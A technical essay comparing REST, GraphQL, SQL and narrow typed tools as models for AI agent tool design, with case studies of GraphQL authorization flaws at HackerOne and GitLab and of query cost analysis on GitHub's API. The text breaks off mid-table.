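# GraphQL, REST and SQL interfaces as precedents for agent tool design

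## Fixed endpoints, query languages and agent tools

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, a shopping app requests a customer's past orders from the shop's server. An API's designers can offer a list of fixed operations, each doing one thing, or a query language, in which the caller describes the data it wants. Most web APIs offer fixed operations, in a style known as REST. SQL, the standard language of relational databases, is a query language, and so is GraphQL, which Facebook developed for its phone apps and released publicly in 2015. Companies now face the same choice when they connect their data to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can call other programs to look up or change information.

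### Who decides the shape of the answer

A REST endpoint is a web address that performs one fixed operation and returns the same fields to every caller. The server's developers choose those fields. In the usual arrangement, as *GraphQL Introduction* (Schrock, 2015) describes it, each object has its own address, and a GET request to that address fetches the object, PUT edits it and DELETE removes it.

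With direct SQL access, the caller decides nearly everything about a request. It specifies the tables, columns, conditions and joins, and it can ask the database to count, sum or sort. It can also change or delete rows if its database account has the rights. However, the caller has to know how the company stores its data, down to the column names.

GraphQL sits between these. The developers of a GraphQL service publish a schema that lists its types, fields and operations, and the caller selects the fields and relations it needs in a single request. Each field has a resolver, a function on the server that fetches the field's value. Schrock, who worked on GraphQL at Facebook, contrasted this with SQL, saying that earlier languages that let a caller pick individual fields had mostly queried the storage engine directly, whereas a GraphQL field can have any code behind it. The caller therefore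 never needs to see a table. The caller can also use a GraphQL query to retrieve the schema itself, a feature called introspection.

GraphQL is deliberately limited, and the GraphQL Foundation's specification rules out arbitrary computation. Unlike in SQL, a caller cannot add up order totals unless the developers have put a field for the sum in the schema. The caller also cannot follow a relation to an unknown depth, which SQL allows. One GraphQL query can return a person's parents, or parents and grandparents if the caller writes out both levels, but not "all ancestors".

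### Twenty unshipped orders, fetched four ways

Suppose someone at a shop wants the 20 oldest unshipped orders with the city of each customer, and that the orders come from 20 different people. Over a plain REST interface the caller sends:

```
GET /orders?status=unshipped&sort=oldest&limit=20
GET /customers/731
GET /customers/209
... and 18 more customers
```

That makes 1 + 20 requests. The first response lists the orders, but each order includes only a customer number, so the caller must request each customer separately. This is under-fetching, where a response contains less than the caller needs and more requests must follow. The customer requests also over-fetch, because each returns the whole record, with name, telephone number, billing address and whatever else the developers included, when the caller wanted one word. The 20 customer requests can run in parallel, but none can start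 until the order list arrives, so the caller waits at least twice. Facebook had this problem with its News Feed. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Facebook GraphQL with Lee Byron*, the feed could appear on a phone while the comments on an item were still loading, because parts of the feed needed separate requests.

A REST designer can reduce both problems, for instance with a parameter that embeds the customer in the order, or with "compact" and "full" versions of each record. Schrock found such versions too coarse, and observed that responses tend to grow over time because every field added for a new app is also sent to old ones.

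In GraphQL the same errand is one request:

```
query {
  orders(status: UNSHIPPED, sort: OLDEST, first: 20) {
    id
    customer {
      city
    }
  }
}
```

The response has the same nesting as the query. It is a list of 20 orders, each with an `id` and a `customer`, and each customer has only a `city`.

In SQL it is one statement:

```
SELECT o.id, c.city
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
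WHERE o.shipped_at IS NULL
ORDER BY o.created_at
LIMIT 20;
```

Whoever writes the SQL query must know that an empty `shipped_at` means "not yet shipped". If the shop also leaves that column empty for cancelled orders, the query runs without an error but returns the wrong list. In the GraphQL version, a developer has defined `UNSHIPPED` once, in the resolver.

The last form is a narrow typed tool, an operation built for an agent that does one defined thing and accepts only parameters of declared types:

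```
list_unshipped_orders(limit: 20)
```

The tool returns 20 order numbers and 20 cities because a developer chose that output, and the code behind it may well be the SQL statement above. Web developers have long built the same thing for screens. Schrock called these "ad hoc endpoints" and treated them as a separate style from REST. In Facebook's experience, they led to orphaned endpoints and duplicated code. Nadel defends them in *REST And GraphQL Are Not Your Only Choices*. Nadel's team owned both the browser code and the server code, so it made a new endpoint for each new screen and deleted the two together when the screen was no longer needed. This was quick and kept experiments from breaking anything else. Nadel would not do this for a public API, where other people control the code that calls it.

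The four forms differ in how they handle a changed request. If the shop now wants postcodes too, the REST caller probably has them already because of over-fetching. The GraphQL caller adds a field to the query, and the SQL caller adds a column. The user of `list_unshipped_orders` has to wait for a developer to change the tool.

### Inside one GraphQL request

The server first parses the GraphQL query above. It reads the text from left to right, splits it into names, numbers and punctuation, and builds a tree with `orders` and its arguments at the top, `id` and `customer` beneath `orders`, and `city` beneath `customer`. If a bracket is missing, the process ends at this step.

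Next the server validates the tree against the schema. A query fails if it includes `town` on a type that only has `city`, or if it includes `customer` without listing any of the customer's fields. As the GraphQL Foundation's *Validation* explains, the server doesn't execute an invalid request, so the caller gets an error message and no partial data. The rules also forbid a fragment, which is a reusable group of fields, from referring to itself, because the resulting loop could produce an endless result.

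Validation checks that a request makes sense, but not that the caller is allowed to see the data. It also does little to stop requests that use a lot of resources. Unless the developers have added their own limit, `first: 20000` is as valid as `first: 20`, since both are whole numbers.

The server then runs the resolvers, starting with the one for `orders`. It passes that resolver the arguments and usually some shared information, such as who is logged in and how to reach the database. The resolver returns 20 order objects, and for each one the server calls the resolvers for `id` and `customer`. The `id` resolver only reads a value that is already there, but the `customer` resolver may have to use a customer number to look up the record. The GraphQL Foundation's *Execution* has a similar example, in which a film character's record contains only the ID numbers of the character's starships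 and the resolver loads each ship separately.

The 1 + 20 pattern still occurs, but inside the data centre instead of over the phone network. Round trips there take far less time, and a developer can collect the 20 customer numbers and look them all up in one database request. But the caller can't see these lookups, and a six-line query can trigger 20 of them or 20,000. Services that accept queries from strangers therefore tend to estimate how much work a query will take before running it.

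Finally, the server assembles the response, normally in the text format JSON, with the results under a key named `data`. If one customer's record fails to load and the schema allows that field to be empty, the server can still return the other 19, with a null in place of the missing record and a description of the failure under a second key, `errors`. The GraphQL Foundation's *Response* calls this a partial response. A program that reads `data` and ignores `errors` will treat the 19 cities as the complete result.

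### Queries and mutations

Everything so far has been a query, which in GraphQL's vocabulary is a read. To change data a caller uses a mutation, and here it loses most of its freedom. The developers name each mutation in the schema in advance and declare the type of every argument. The shop might offer this one:

```
markOrderShipped(orderId: ID!, trackingNumber: String!): Order
```

The exclamation marks make both arguments required. A caller can choose which fields of the updated order to get back, but it cannot define new kinds of changes. In SQL, `UPDATE orders SET shipped_at = now()` without a `WHERE` clause marks every order as shipped. A GraphQL caller can do that only if a developer has written a mutation for it.

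How strictly a GraphQL interface constrains callers depends on its developers. The GraphQL Foundation's *Mutations* recommends purpose-built mutations, such as `updateHumanName`, over a general `updateHuman` with many optional arguments, partly because the schema can then make the necessary values mandatory. The guide also notes that the specification allows side effects only in top-level mutation fields, but nothing technical stops a developer from writing a query resolver that changes data, so developers must keep queries read-only themselves. Several mutations in one request run in order, without rollback, so if a caller deletes two starships and the second deletion fails, the first ship stays deleted.

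A GraphQL service thus combines a query language for reading with a fixed list of operations for writing. Because it is a fixed operation, a well-made mutation is very close to a narrow typed tool. For agents, the interface for reads is harder to choose.

### From REST to GraphQL

REST is the oldest of the three web styles here. Roy Fielding named it in his 2000 dissertation, whose fifth chapter, *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, derives it as an architectural style for large hypermedia systems such as the web. As O'Reilly's *Resources and Representations* points out, REST is a set of design constraints and has no official standard like the one for HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. People now apply the name to almost any interface made of web addresses and HTTP verbs, including many that ignore some of the constraints.

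Facebook tried a query language early. In February 2007 it opened Facebook Query Language (FQL) to outside developers, who could write SQL-style requests against tables that Facebook defined:

```
SELECT status_id, message, time, source FROM status WHERE uid = me()
```

FQL remained available until August 2016, long after Facebook had chosen GraphQL for its own apps. GraphQL came out of a 2012 project to rebuild the iPhone and Android apps, which needed News Feed as data instead of the finished web pages the server had been sending. According to Facebook's September 2015 account, its engineers considered REST resources and FQL tables but disliked both because app developers think about objects connected to one another, and these interfaces made them think about addresses, keys and table joins.

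GraphQL also made it easier to support old versions of Facebook's apps. Facebook released its apps every two weeks and promised to keep each version working for at least two years, so Schrock calculated that at least 52 versions per platform were querying the servers at any time. Each version contained its own queries, so developers could add fields for new versions without sending extra data to old ones. Facebook published a draft specification and a reference implementation of GraphQL in mid-2015.

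GraphQL has grown since then without displacing REST. Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs, surveys developers every year. Its *2025 State of the API Report* (2025), based on more than 5,700 respondents, reported that 93% used REST and 33% used GraphQL, with many teams using both. GraphQL's share was 24% in 2021 and 28% in 2022, according to the *2022 State of the API Report* (2022), and 29% in the *2023 State of the API Report* (2023). REST fell from 92% to 86% between 2021 and 2023 before rising to 93%, and webhooks (messages that a server sends unprompted when something happens) rose from 36% to 50% between the 2023 and 2025 reports. Some of these changes may come from differences in who answered or how Postman asked, so GraphQL's slow rise is more reliable than any single change along the way. SQL is a much more common skill than GraphQL. Stack Overflow's *Developer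 Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, lists it among the five most-used technologies, along with JavaScript and Python.

The people who maintain GraphQL now present it as a language for AI. In *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*, Byron (2025) recommended several changes in the new edition, the first in four years, as useful for AI. One lets authors attach written descriptions to their queries, which gives a language model more information. Another lets a schema require exactly one of several inputs, so that a caller can look up a customer by number or by email address but cannot send both. The slogan for the keynotes at the GraphQL Foundation's 2026 conference was "GraphQL can and must be the language of AI" (GraphQL Foundation, 2026). These sources are advocating for GraphQL, and the strength of their case depends on how agents actually reach data.

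### How an agent calls a tool

A language model produces only text, so a program around it has to act on that text, for example by connecting to a shop's server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises the connection between such programs and outside services. A company that wants agents to use its data runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol.

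When the agent program connects, it asks the MCP server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a declaration of the parameters:

```
{
  "name": "list_unshipped_orders",
  "description": "Orders not yet shipped, oldest first, with customer city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "limit": { "type": "integer", "maximum": 100 } },
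    "required": ["limit"]
  }
}
```

The agent program sends the model these definitions with the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and its arguments, here `limit: 20`. The agent program passes the call to the MCP server, which runs the tool's code and returns the result. The agent program adds that result to the model's input, and the model either makes another call or answers the user.

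All of this text takes up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. The definition above is very roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) long. Two hundred tools of that size would fill about 20,000 tokens before the user had asked anything, unless the agent program loaded definitions only when the model needed them. Results take up more space. In the REST version of the shop example, an agent with one tool per endpoint would load 20 complete customer records into its context to get 20 city names. A phone app can discard the unneeded fields and lose only some bandwidth, but a model has to process them, and in most setups they stay in its context for the rest of the task.

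Watson (2025), in *Building MCP Tools with GraphQL*, encountered this in an MCP server for a public database of rocket launches. The server followed a common pattern, with a brief tool and a detailed tool for each kind of record. Most of the code in its `launches_list` tool only picked eleven values out of each launch and discarded the rest. Watson also objects that tools that mirror endpoints leave the model to plan the sequence of requests, which adds calls and chances for confusion. Watson proposes that developers write GraphQL operations that select the right fields and offer each operation as a tool, so that the GraphQL server does the joining. Watson works for Apollo, which sells GraphQL software, and the post demonstrates the method without measuring tokens or accuracy. A single well-chosen REST endpoint, or the SQL statement above wrapped in a tool, would save the same context.

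Apollo's MCP server also has an introspection option, which lets the model explore the schema piece by piece and write its own queries. Whoever installs the server therefore has to decide whether to give an agent a fixed list of operations or the whole query language.

### The choice for agents

If the shop chooses the query language, it can offer one tool, `run_graphql` or `run_sql`, whose only parameter is a string containing a query. The string type accepts almost any input, so all the checking has to happen behind the tool's interface. The tool's definition is tiny, but the model also needs to learn the schema, which takes up context. This design lets the agent answer questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether late orders cluster in particular cities, but it runs queries that nobody at the shop has read.

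If the shop chooses a fixed list of operations, a developer has looked at everything the agent can do, and each operation puts a known load on the system and returns known fields. The agent can't answer a question the list doesn't cover until someone writes another tool, so the list grows.

Giving agents an open query language risks unauthorised or excessive calls. In Postman's 2025 survey, 51% of developers were concerned about such calls from AI agents, while only 24% designed their APIs with agents in mind and 10% used MCP regularly. Operators of query interfaces have worked on both problems for years. They check permissions on individual fields, limit query cost, and accept only trusted documents, which are GraphQL operations that a developer has approved in advance and that the caller invokes by an identifier. They built these defences for apps and human programmers. Whether an agent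 should get the query language or a fixed list of operations depends on how well the defences worked for those callers, and on how much they still protect when a language model writes the request.

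## Permission checks on every field at HackerOne and GitLab

A REST server can usually check permissions once per request, because the web address and the HTTP verb identify the operation. A GraphQL service normally receives every request at one address. According to the guide to GraphQL Ruby, a library for building such services, the permission a request needs depends on the text of the query. A check in front of the whole service can establish who the caller is, but not whether the caller may see everything the query selects.

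HackerOne and GitLab both had to decide where to put the finer permission checks. HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws. GitLab makes software for storing and reviewing code. Both companies also have bounty programs for their own services and publish many of the results, so what went wrong is well documented.

### One private report, two paths

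Suppose a site stores reports about security flaws, and only the person who filed a report and the company that received it may read it. Part of the schema looks like this:

```
type Query {
  report(id: ID!): Report
  user(name: String!): User
}

type User {
  name: String
  reports: [Report]
}

type Report {
  title: String
  vulnerability: String
  reporter: User
}
```

A developer adds a permission check to the resolver for `report`, so a stranger who requests report 512 gets a null. Another developer wrote the resolver for `User.reports` for an account page where people see only their own reports, so it loads all of a user's reports without checking permissions. A stranger can still get the title of report 512 by looking up its author and selecting `reports { title }`.

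The site could add a second check there, but every field that returns a `Report` gives callers another path to a report, and developers keep adding such fields. The guide to GraphQL Ruby recommends checking permissions on the object instead. The server treats each object in a query like a separate GET request, and each mutation like a separate API call. A check on the `Report` type then applies however the caller reached the report, even in a query the server has never received before.

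Some schemas let callers create their own path to another user's data. dvnblj's *Cross-User Message Traversal via Unvalidated GraphQL Relation (IDOR)* describes a chat application that refused direct requests for another user's messages, but let users link a new message to an earlier one without checking who owned it. The application then returned everything reachable from the new message, including the other user's conversation. The vendor patched this on 25 April 2026, ten days after the report.

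A server that checks permissions on every object still has to decide how much of each object to show. On HackerOne, the researcher who filed a report can see its title and the description of the vulnerability, but not which employee is handling it. The company's team can see all three. Once the company publishes the report, anyone can see the title, and also the description if the company chose full disclosure.

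### Leaks through HackerOne's GraphQL service

Many GraphQL services have a field called `node`, which fetches an object of almost any type from a single global identifier. This is convenient for apps that need to refresh one item, but it also adds another way to reach every type it covers. Jobert Abma, a HackerOne co-founder, found that the company had left one of these routes unprotected, and described the problem in *Embedded submission form UUIDs can be enumerated through GraphQL node interface* (jobert, 2019). Each of HackerOne's embedded submission forms had a long random identifier that nobody could guess, and anyone who had it could read details of the private program behind the form. But each form also had a sequential database number, and the `node` field accepted identifiers based on that number and returned the form, including its random identifier.

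HackerOne disclosed the flaw on 11 January 2019. The `node` field didn't check whether the caller was allowed to see the form, and the `Team` object behind the form didn't sufficiently restrict what anyone with the random identifier could see.

A larger leak followed on 31 January 2019, a little over a month after HackerOne released a new GraphQL feature. Two researchers, yashrs and milindpurswani, could read other users' email addresses and details of their account security settings. johnk's *8 High-Impact Bugs and How HackerOne Customers Avoided a Breach* reports that they could also get internal notes and the policies of some private programs. HackerOne had deliberately let anyone query its users, since researchers have public profiles, but had failed to withhold those users' confidential fields. The company put in a short-term fix two hours after reproducing the problem, concluded that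 no criminals had exploited it, and paid $20,000.

HackerOne caused the next year's leak when it moved invitations from REST to GraphQL. A customer who invites a researcher by username must not see the researcher's email address. HackerOne's REST framework had enforced this rule, but its engineers did not carry it over correctly to GraphQL, according to a company statement quoted in Cluley's *HackerOne rewards bughunter who found critical security hole in… HackerOne*. The company released the feature on 10 February 2020, and a researcher called msdian7 found the leak the next day. HackerOne fixed it within hours. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Earns $8,500 for Vulnerability in HackerOne Platform* reported a reward of $7,500 plus a $1,000 bonus for finding the flaw so soon after the launch.

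Other leaks each involved a single field. *Top reports from HackerOne program at HackerOne*, a public list of disclosed reports, shows four $2,500 bounties for leaks of different information on the `Team` object: a private comment, the sources of a team's reports, the number of researchers on its whitelist, and the names and permissions of its groups. It also shows a $7,500 bounty for a flaw that let logged-out visitors read the titles of certain private reports. According to Vulners' *View Titles of Private Reports with pending email invitation*, the affected reports had a pending invitation to a collaborator. The list's bounty amounts are incomplete, since it shows $0 for the January 2019 leak that earned $20,000.

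### The protected-attribute layer

HackerOne's engineers had expected this kind of problem. When they first proposed GraphQL, colleagues worried about opening the database to arbitrary queries, so the engineers built a layer between GraphQL and the database. siebejan, in *The $30,000 Gem*, describes this layer, a Ruby library called Protected Attribute. For each type of object, a developer lists the fields and the condition for reading each one. The example for a report comes to this:

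| Field | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| `id`, `title` | participants, or anyone if the report is public |
| `vulnerability` | participants, or anyone if the report is public and fully disclosed |
| `assigned_to` | members of the company's team |
| a feature still in development | users for whom HackerOne has switched it on |

When a query reaches a report, the code first determines the current user's role for that report (reporter, team member or other). It then collects the report's relevant properties, such as whether it is public, and the list of trial features switched on for the user. It uses the role, properties and feature list to wrap the report in a protective object. Whenever other code reads a field through this wrapper, the wrapper checks the condition for that field and returns the real value if the condition holds or an empty one if it doesn't.

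For a report that is public but only partly disclosed, a stranger gets the title, but `vulnerability` and `assigned_to` are empty. The researcher who filed the report also gets `vulnerability`. The engineers wanted any colleague to be able to find out within seconds who may read a field, and a short list of conditions in one file makes that realistic. But a caller can't tell a hidden value from a missing one, so a program that reads an empty `assigned_to` may conclude that nobody is handling the report.

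Hiding a whole row is much easier than hiding a field. The developer adds a condition to the database query, and the database leaves the row out before it sorts, counts or returns anything. To hide a field, the service has to return the row with some values blank, and the choice of values depends on the user's relationship to that row and on the row's current state. A list of 50 reports may need 50 separate decisions about `vulnerability`. HackerOne therefore made these decisions in its application, after the database query had run.

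The database therefore still works with the hidden values. siebejan gives the example of a stranger who can't read a report's title but can sort by it. If the report appears between titles starting with C and E, its title probably starts with D. With enough time, the stranger could work out the whole title. When the engineers described the layer, they knew about this gap but had not yet closed it.

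Researchers later found related leaks in HackerOne's service. Vulners' *Private information exposed through GraphQL filters* summarises a case in which a simple filter on a protected attribute correctly returned nothing, but a filter that combined conditions with "or" bypassed the protection. *Private information exposed through GraphQL search endpoints aggregates* (reigertje, 2023) reports that grouped totals in search results could reveal the names of private programs.

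Another leak came from response times alone. jobert (2020) explains in *GraphQL node interface for ActiveResource models lacks encoding for resource identifier* that the `node` field passed part of an identifier unchecked to an internal payments service. The caller received only an error message, which took about 2 seconds to arrive if matching payments existed and about 0.4 seconds if none did. An outsider could use this difference to learn roughly how many payments a researcher had received, or whether a company ran a private program.

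The conditions can also be wrong. HackerOne let people read a checklist if they had claimed one of its items. Unclaimed items have no user recorded, and neither do logged-out visitors. The code treated the two empty values as a match, so every anonymous visitor counted as a claimer. Visitors could still read only the checklist's own fields, such as its name and expiry date, because the team, the items and the responses each had their own protection (jobert, 2020, *Unauthenticated users can obtain information about Checklist objects with unclaimed ChecklistCheck objects*). If HackerOne had checked permissions only at the entry point, the same mistake would have exposed everything connected to the checklist.

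### Readers who could write at GitLab

GitLab's developers can attach permission checks to types, fields and resolvers, including those for mutations, and the checks use the same policy system as the rest of the application. According to GitLab's *GraphQL Authorization*, when a check fails, a single object becomes null, and a list loses the objects that the user may not see. The server removes them after dividing the list into pages, so a page of 20 may arrive with 17 items, and the caller can infer that three confidential ones exist. GitLab therefore advises developers to load only permitted records and to treat the later check as a backstop.

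HackerOne's leaks exposed data, whereas the GitLab flaws from 2025 and 2026 discussed here let callers change data that they should only have been able to read.

The first advisory of 2026 concerns GLQL, GitLab's own language for searching and displaying its data. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-14592* (2026), published on 11 February, a logged-in user could submit GraphQL mutations through the GLQL endpoint and carry out unauthorised operations. The entry classifies the fault as missing authorization. A search endpoint does not need to accept mutations, so the natural check would have been to refuse any request containing one. GitLab rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 on the usual 10-point scale, and fixed it in versions 18.6.6, 18.7.4 and 18.8.4.

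In October 2025 GitLab fixed a similar flaw, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Security Update*. Some mutations checked a token's scope incorrectly, which let users with read-only API tokens change vulnerability records. In July 2026 GitLab disclosed another flaw, which let users with the auditor role edit records of compliance violations, according to Red Hat's *Auditor-level users can modify compliance records via improper authorization in GraphQL* (2026).

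On 17 August 2026 GitLab released an emergency patch for two more vulnerabilities. One of them, CVE-2026-19650, involved GET requests. By convention a GET request only reads data, and a browser sends one when it follows a link or loads an image from another site, often with the user's login cookie attached. Websites therefore require extra proof, such as a secret token in the form, before they accept a request that changes something. GitLab (2026) explains that its server did not properly validate multiplexed requests, which contain several GraphQL operations at once, and so could run mutations sent by GET. The server lacked a check that refuses a GET request if any operation inside it is a mutation.

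This attack, called cross-site request forgery, required no GitLab account, but a victim's browser had to send the request. ThaiCERT's *GitLab Releases Emergency Patch for Critical GraphQL Vulnerability Affecting Self-Managed Servers* (2026) notes that the need for user interaction made the flaw less severe than the other one. GitLab scored it 7.1.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-19478, scored 9.4. Under certain conditions, anyone on the internet could use a directive to modify or delete public projects and user data without logging in. A directive is an instruction starting with `@` that a caller adds to a query to change how the server processes part of it. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that public analyses identify the directive as `@gl_introduced`. GitLab's advisory classifies the fault as code injection and doesn't name the missing check. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-19478*,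 the server processed the directive before it applied the permission rules, so mutations ran as if the caller had permission.

GitLab had already patched its own hosted service, so the danger was to organisations that run GitLab themselves. On 20 August ThaiCERT had no evidence of attacks. However, CyberExperts, citing The Hacker News, reported that the security firm watchTowr reproduced the flaw within minutes of disclosure and then saw attackers use it against its decoy servers.

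In all five cases GitLab meant to restrict a caller to reading, whether by endpoint, HTTP verb, token, role or lack of a login. A REST server can enforce much of this before it reads the request body, because the verb and the address show whether the caller wants to change something. In GraphQL the word `mutation` is inside the query text, and a multiplexed request contains several query texts. The server has to parse all of them before it can determine whether the request would change anything, and every route into the GraphQL engine has to enforce the same restriction.

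### In the resolver, in shared code or in the database

The simplest place for a permission check is the resolver. GraphQL's *Authorization* gives the example of a blog where only the author may read a draft. The resolver for the post's `body` checks whether the author's ID matches the logged-in user's and returns either the text or null. This is fine for a prototype, but a real company also needs the rule in its REST API, its website and its exports. If developers write the rule separately in each place, the copies become inconsistent. HackerOne's invitation leak happened this way, because the rule was correct in REST but faulty in GraphQL.

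The guide therefore recommends putting the rule in the business-logic layer, the shared code that all of a company's interfaces call. The resolver passes the user and the post to a function there, which decides what to return. Developers can also test this function without writing any GraphQL. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, requires this placement at the two stricter of its three levels. HackerOne's protected-attribute layer works similarly, since the wrapper applies the same conditions whichever resolver reads the report.

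Shared code only helps if every resolver uses it, though, and it may not receive enough information about the request. In the GET flaw, the victim was logged in and might well have had permission to make the change, so a business-logic check would have approved it. The GraphQL guide advises passing the full user object to the business-logic layer instead of the token, but a function that receives only the user can't check whether the token was read-only. The API layer has to check the HTTP verb and the token's scope itself or pass them to the business-logic layer.

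Permission rules in the database apply to every interface, including a resolver whose author forgot the check. With row-level security, the database checks whether the current user may see each row and filters out hidden rows before any sorting, counting or paging, which would prevent GitLab's short pages. But this requires passing the end user's identity to the database, and many applications connect to it through one shared account.

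Row rules also don't hide fields. Database column permissions normally cover a column in every row, so they can't express a rule like "anyone may read the vulnerability if the report is fully disclosed". Developers can work around this by moving sensitive columns to a separate table with its own row rules, or by querying a view that blanks values row by row. Either way, they have to rebuild in the database what HackerOne wrote as a few conditions in Ruby. For a service like HackerOne's, it makes more sense to filter rows in the database and fields in shared code, and to let callers sort and filter only by fields they can read.

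### REST services have the same flaw

These problems are arguably not specific to GraphQL. Broken object-level authorization, where a server returns an object to any caller who supplies its identifier, is also common in REST services. The vulnerability database GCVE lists 5,434 entries for the general class of flaw, in all kinds of software. HackerOne's fixed endpoints have leaked data too. Vulners' *Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR) Allows Viewing Private Report Details* describes one that exposed private reports, and *The /reports/:id.json endpoint discloses potentially sensitive user attributes* (avinash_, 2025) describes another.

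General filters are also dangerous outside GraphQL. GCVE describes a content-management API that accepted a `where` parameter in its URLs. An outsider could use it to test guesses about hidden fields in a connected table of administrators, eventually recover a password-reset token, and take over an administrator's account.

Fixed endpoints need permission checks too, as the objection says, but GraphQL makes it easier to miss one because there are more paths to the same data and some of them are old. Fields that a service keeps for old versions of an app, as Facebook did, need checks for as long as they exist. In 2026 a researcher found a missed check on an old field in WPGraphQL, which adds GraphQL to WordPress websites. According to an entry in GitLab's advisory database, the developers had designed a feature to stop outsiders from finding out which usernames existed, but a deprecated field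 still returned the full user object for any author's name.

GraphQL interfaces, which are lists of fields that several types share, can also expose protected data. StackHawk, which sells security testing, warns that a developer may protect a field on one type but leave it readable through the interface. GitLab avoids this by always applying the underlying type's permission checks.

A GraphQL service can attach one check to a type that applies on every path to it, whereas a REST team has to remember to add the check at each endpoint that returns the object. HackerOne adopted GraphQL partly for this reason. These cases don't show which style leaks data more often overall. HackerOne pays skilled people to search its service, so a long list of findings there partly reflects how hard they looked.

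A narrow interface gives little protection if the server doesn't check permissions. Salt Labs' *API Threat Research* (2021) examined a financial platform whose mobile apps used GraphQL. The apps made payments through `doPayment`, a fixed mutation with that single function. But the server never checked that the logged-in user owned the account, so the researchers could submit a $100 transfer from someone else's account. Salt Labs, part of a company that sells API security, argues that GraphQL's nested queries make authorization harder and that REST has suitable controls built in if developers implement the standard login protocols properly. Yet the platform also relied on an outside service that returned customers' receipts at ordinary web addresses without requiring a login.

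## Estimating query cost on GitHub's public API

A caller can overload a service by requesting too much data, even if it has permission to read all of it. GitHub, a code-hosting site, lets its users send GraphQL queries about repositories, the issues filed against them and the comments on those issues. Outsiders write these queries, so GitHub can't approve them in advance, as a company can with queries from its own apps. Instead, it uses the text of each query to estimate how much data the query could return, and refuses those with the largest estimates before running them.

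### A million objects from one request

REST services commonly limit load by counting requests. This works tolerably well because, as ChilliCream's *Cost Analysis* points out, each endpoint has a predictable cost. `GET /users` returns one page of users and takes about the same server time whenever someone calls it. In GraphQL the caller decides how much work goes into a request. The query below asks for 100 of the user's repositories, 100 issues from each and 100 comments on each issue:

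```
query {
  viewer {
    repositories(first: 100) {
      nodes {
        issues(first: 100) {
          nodes {
            comments(first: 100) {
              nodes { bodyText }
            }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

GitHub wraps most lists in an object called a connection, which holds the items under `nodes` along with information for fetching the next page. If every list is full, the response contains:

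```
100 repositories                     100
100 × 100 issues                  10,000
100 × 100 × 100 comments       1,000,000
                               ---------
total                          1,010,100
```

Nesting a fourth list of 100 would take a few more lines of query and add another 100 million objects. Under a limit on the number of requests, the query would count as one request with or without the fourth list.

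The schema determines how large a response a query can request. *An Empirical Study of GraphQL Schemas* (Wittern, Cha and colleagues, 2019) worked out the largest possible response for 16 commercial schemas and 8,399 open-source ones. If at most K lists can nest inside one another, and each holds up to D objects, the largest response grows roughly with D to the power K. Many schemas have no maximum K because they contain a loop, such as a user with a list of friends, who are also users with lists of friends. Callers can then nest lists to any depth, and the response can grow exponentially with the length of the query. In the study's example, a query with four fields for the names of third-degree friends, ten at each step, returns 1,111 fields.

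Of the 16 commercial schemas, 14 allowed responses to grow exponentially, and the other two allowed them to grow with the square or the cube of the list length. The share was only 38.3% among the open-source schemas, but many of those were tiny. Among the 1,739 larger ones, it was 81.3%.

Page limits would reduce the damage, but developers applied them inconsistently. No commercial schema had a size argument on every field that returns a plain list, and ten had none on any such field. The researchers recognised these arguments by names such as `first` and `limit`, so they may have missed some. A schema also doesn't show whether the server refuses expensive queries. *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (Cha, Davis and colleagues, 2020) therefore reviewed the documentation of 30 public GraphQL APIs. Only five described any analysis of query cost, and three others limited the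 number of requests. The remaining 22 mentioned no protection against excessive use.

### Depth limits, repeated fields and batches

A depth limit is easy to add. The server counts how many levels of fields a query has and refuses it above a maximum, say five. This would refuse the following query, which has six levels but returns only five objects:

```
{ order(id: 7) { customer { address { country { currency { code } } } } } }
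```

It would accept this one, in a schema with plain lists, which has four levels and can return a million comments:

```
{ repositories(first: 100) { issues(first: 100) { comments(first: 100) { body } } } }
```

At the time of the 2020 study, the local business review site Yelp refused queries more than four levels deep. Cha and colleagues noted that callers could still write resource-intensive queries within that limit by nesting large lists. GraphQL's *Security* guide recommends a separate, lower limit on how deeply lists may nest. This is an improvement because each nested list multiplies the number of items a query can return, but the limit treats a list of two items the same as a list of 100.

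Callers can also make a query wide instead of deep. GraphQL lets a caller rename a field in the response, which is called an alias, so the same field can appear in a query many times:

```
query {
  viewer {
    friends1: friends(limit: 100) { name }
    friends2: friends(limit: 100) { name }
    ... and 98 more
  }
}
```

This query is only three levels deep and counts as one request, but the server has to fetch 100 lists. If a service limits password guessing by counting requests, and login is a mutation, an attacker can use aliases to put 100 guesses in one request. Batching several operations into one HTTP request, as GitLab's multiplexed requests do, has a similar effect.

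The GraphQL guide recommends capping aliases and batch sizes as well as depth. But legitimate apps also use batches to save round trips, and none of these caps accounts for some fields needing much more computation than others. An estimate of query cost can combine depth, width, list sizes and computationally heavy fields in one number.

### Calculating an upper bound

One way to estimate a query's cost is to step through it against the real data and count the objects. This is accurate, but it adds load to the server and only works if the data source can report list sizes efficiently. Cha and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, developed a method that needs only the query, the schema and a small configuration file.

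The method makes two assumptions about lists. If the caller gives a limit, such as `first: 100`, the server returns no more items than that. If the caller gives no limit, the list is no longer than a default that the service's developers have configured. The developers also record which arguments act as limits and which lists they apply to. In GitHub's schema, the caller puts `first: 100` on `repositories`, but the list is one level down, in `nodes`, so the analysis has to apply the limit there. Developers who can't say how long a list might be can set its default to infinity, though the researchers urge them to bound every list instead.

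Query cost has two measures. **Type complexity** is the weighted number of objects in the response, which indicates how much data the service and the caller must handle. **Resolve complexity** is the weighted number of resolver calls, which indicates how much work the server does. In the simplest configuration, every object and every resolver that returns an object or a list of objects has a weight of 1, and plain values such as names have a weight of 0.

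The calculation follows the structure of the query. In this table, *w* is the weight of a field's resolver or type, *l* is the maximum length of its list, and *inner* is the cost of everything inside the field's braces:

| Field returns | Resolve complexity | Type complexity |
|---|---|---|
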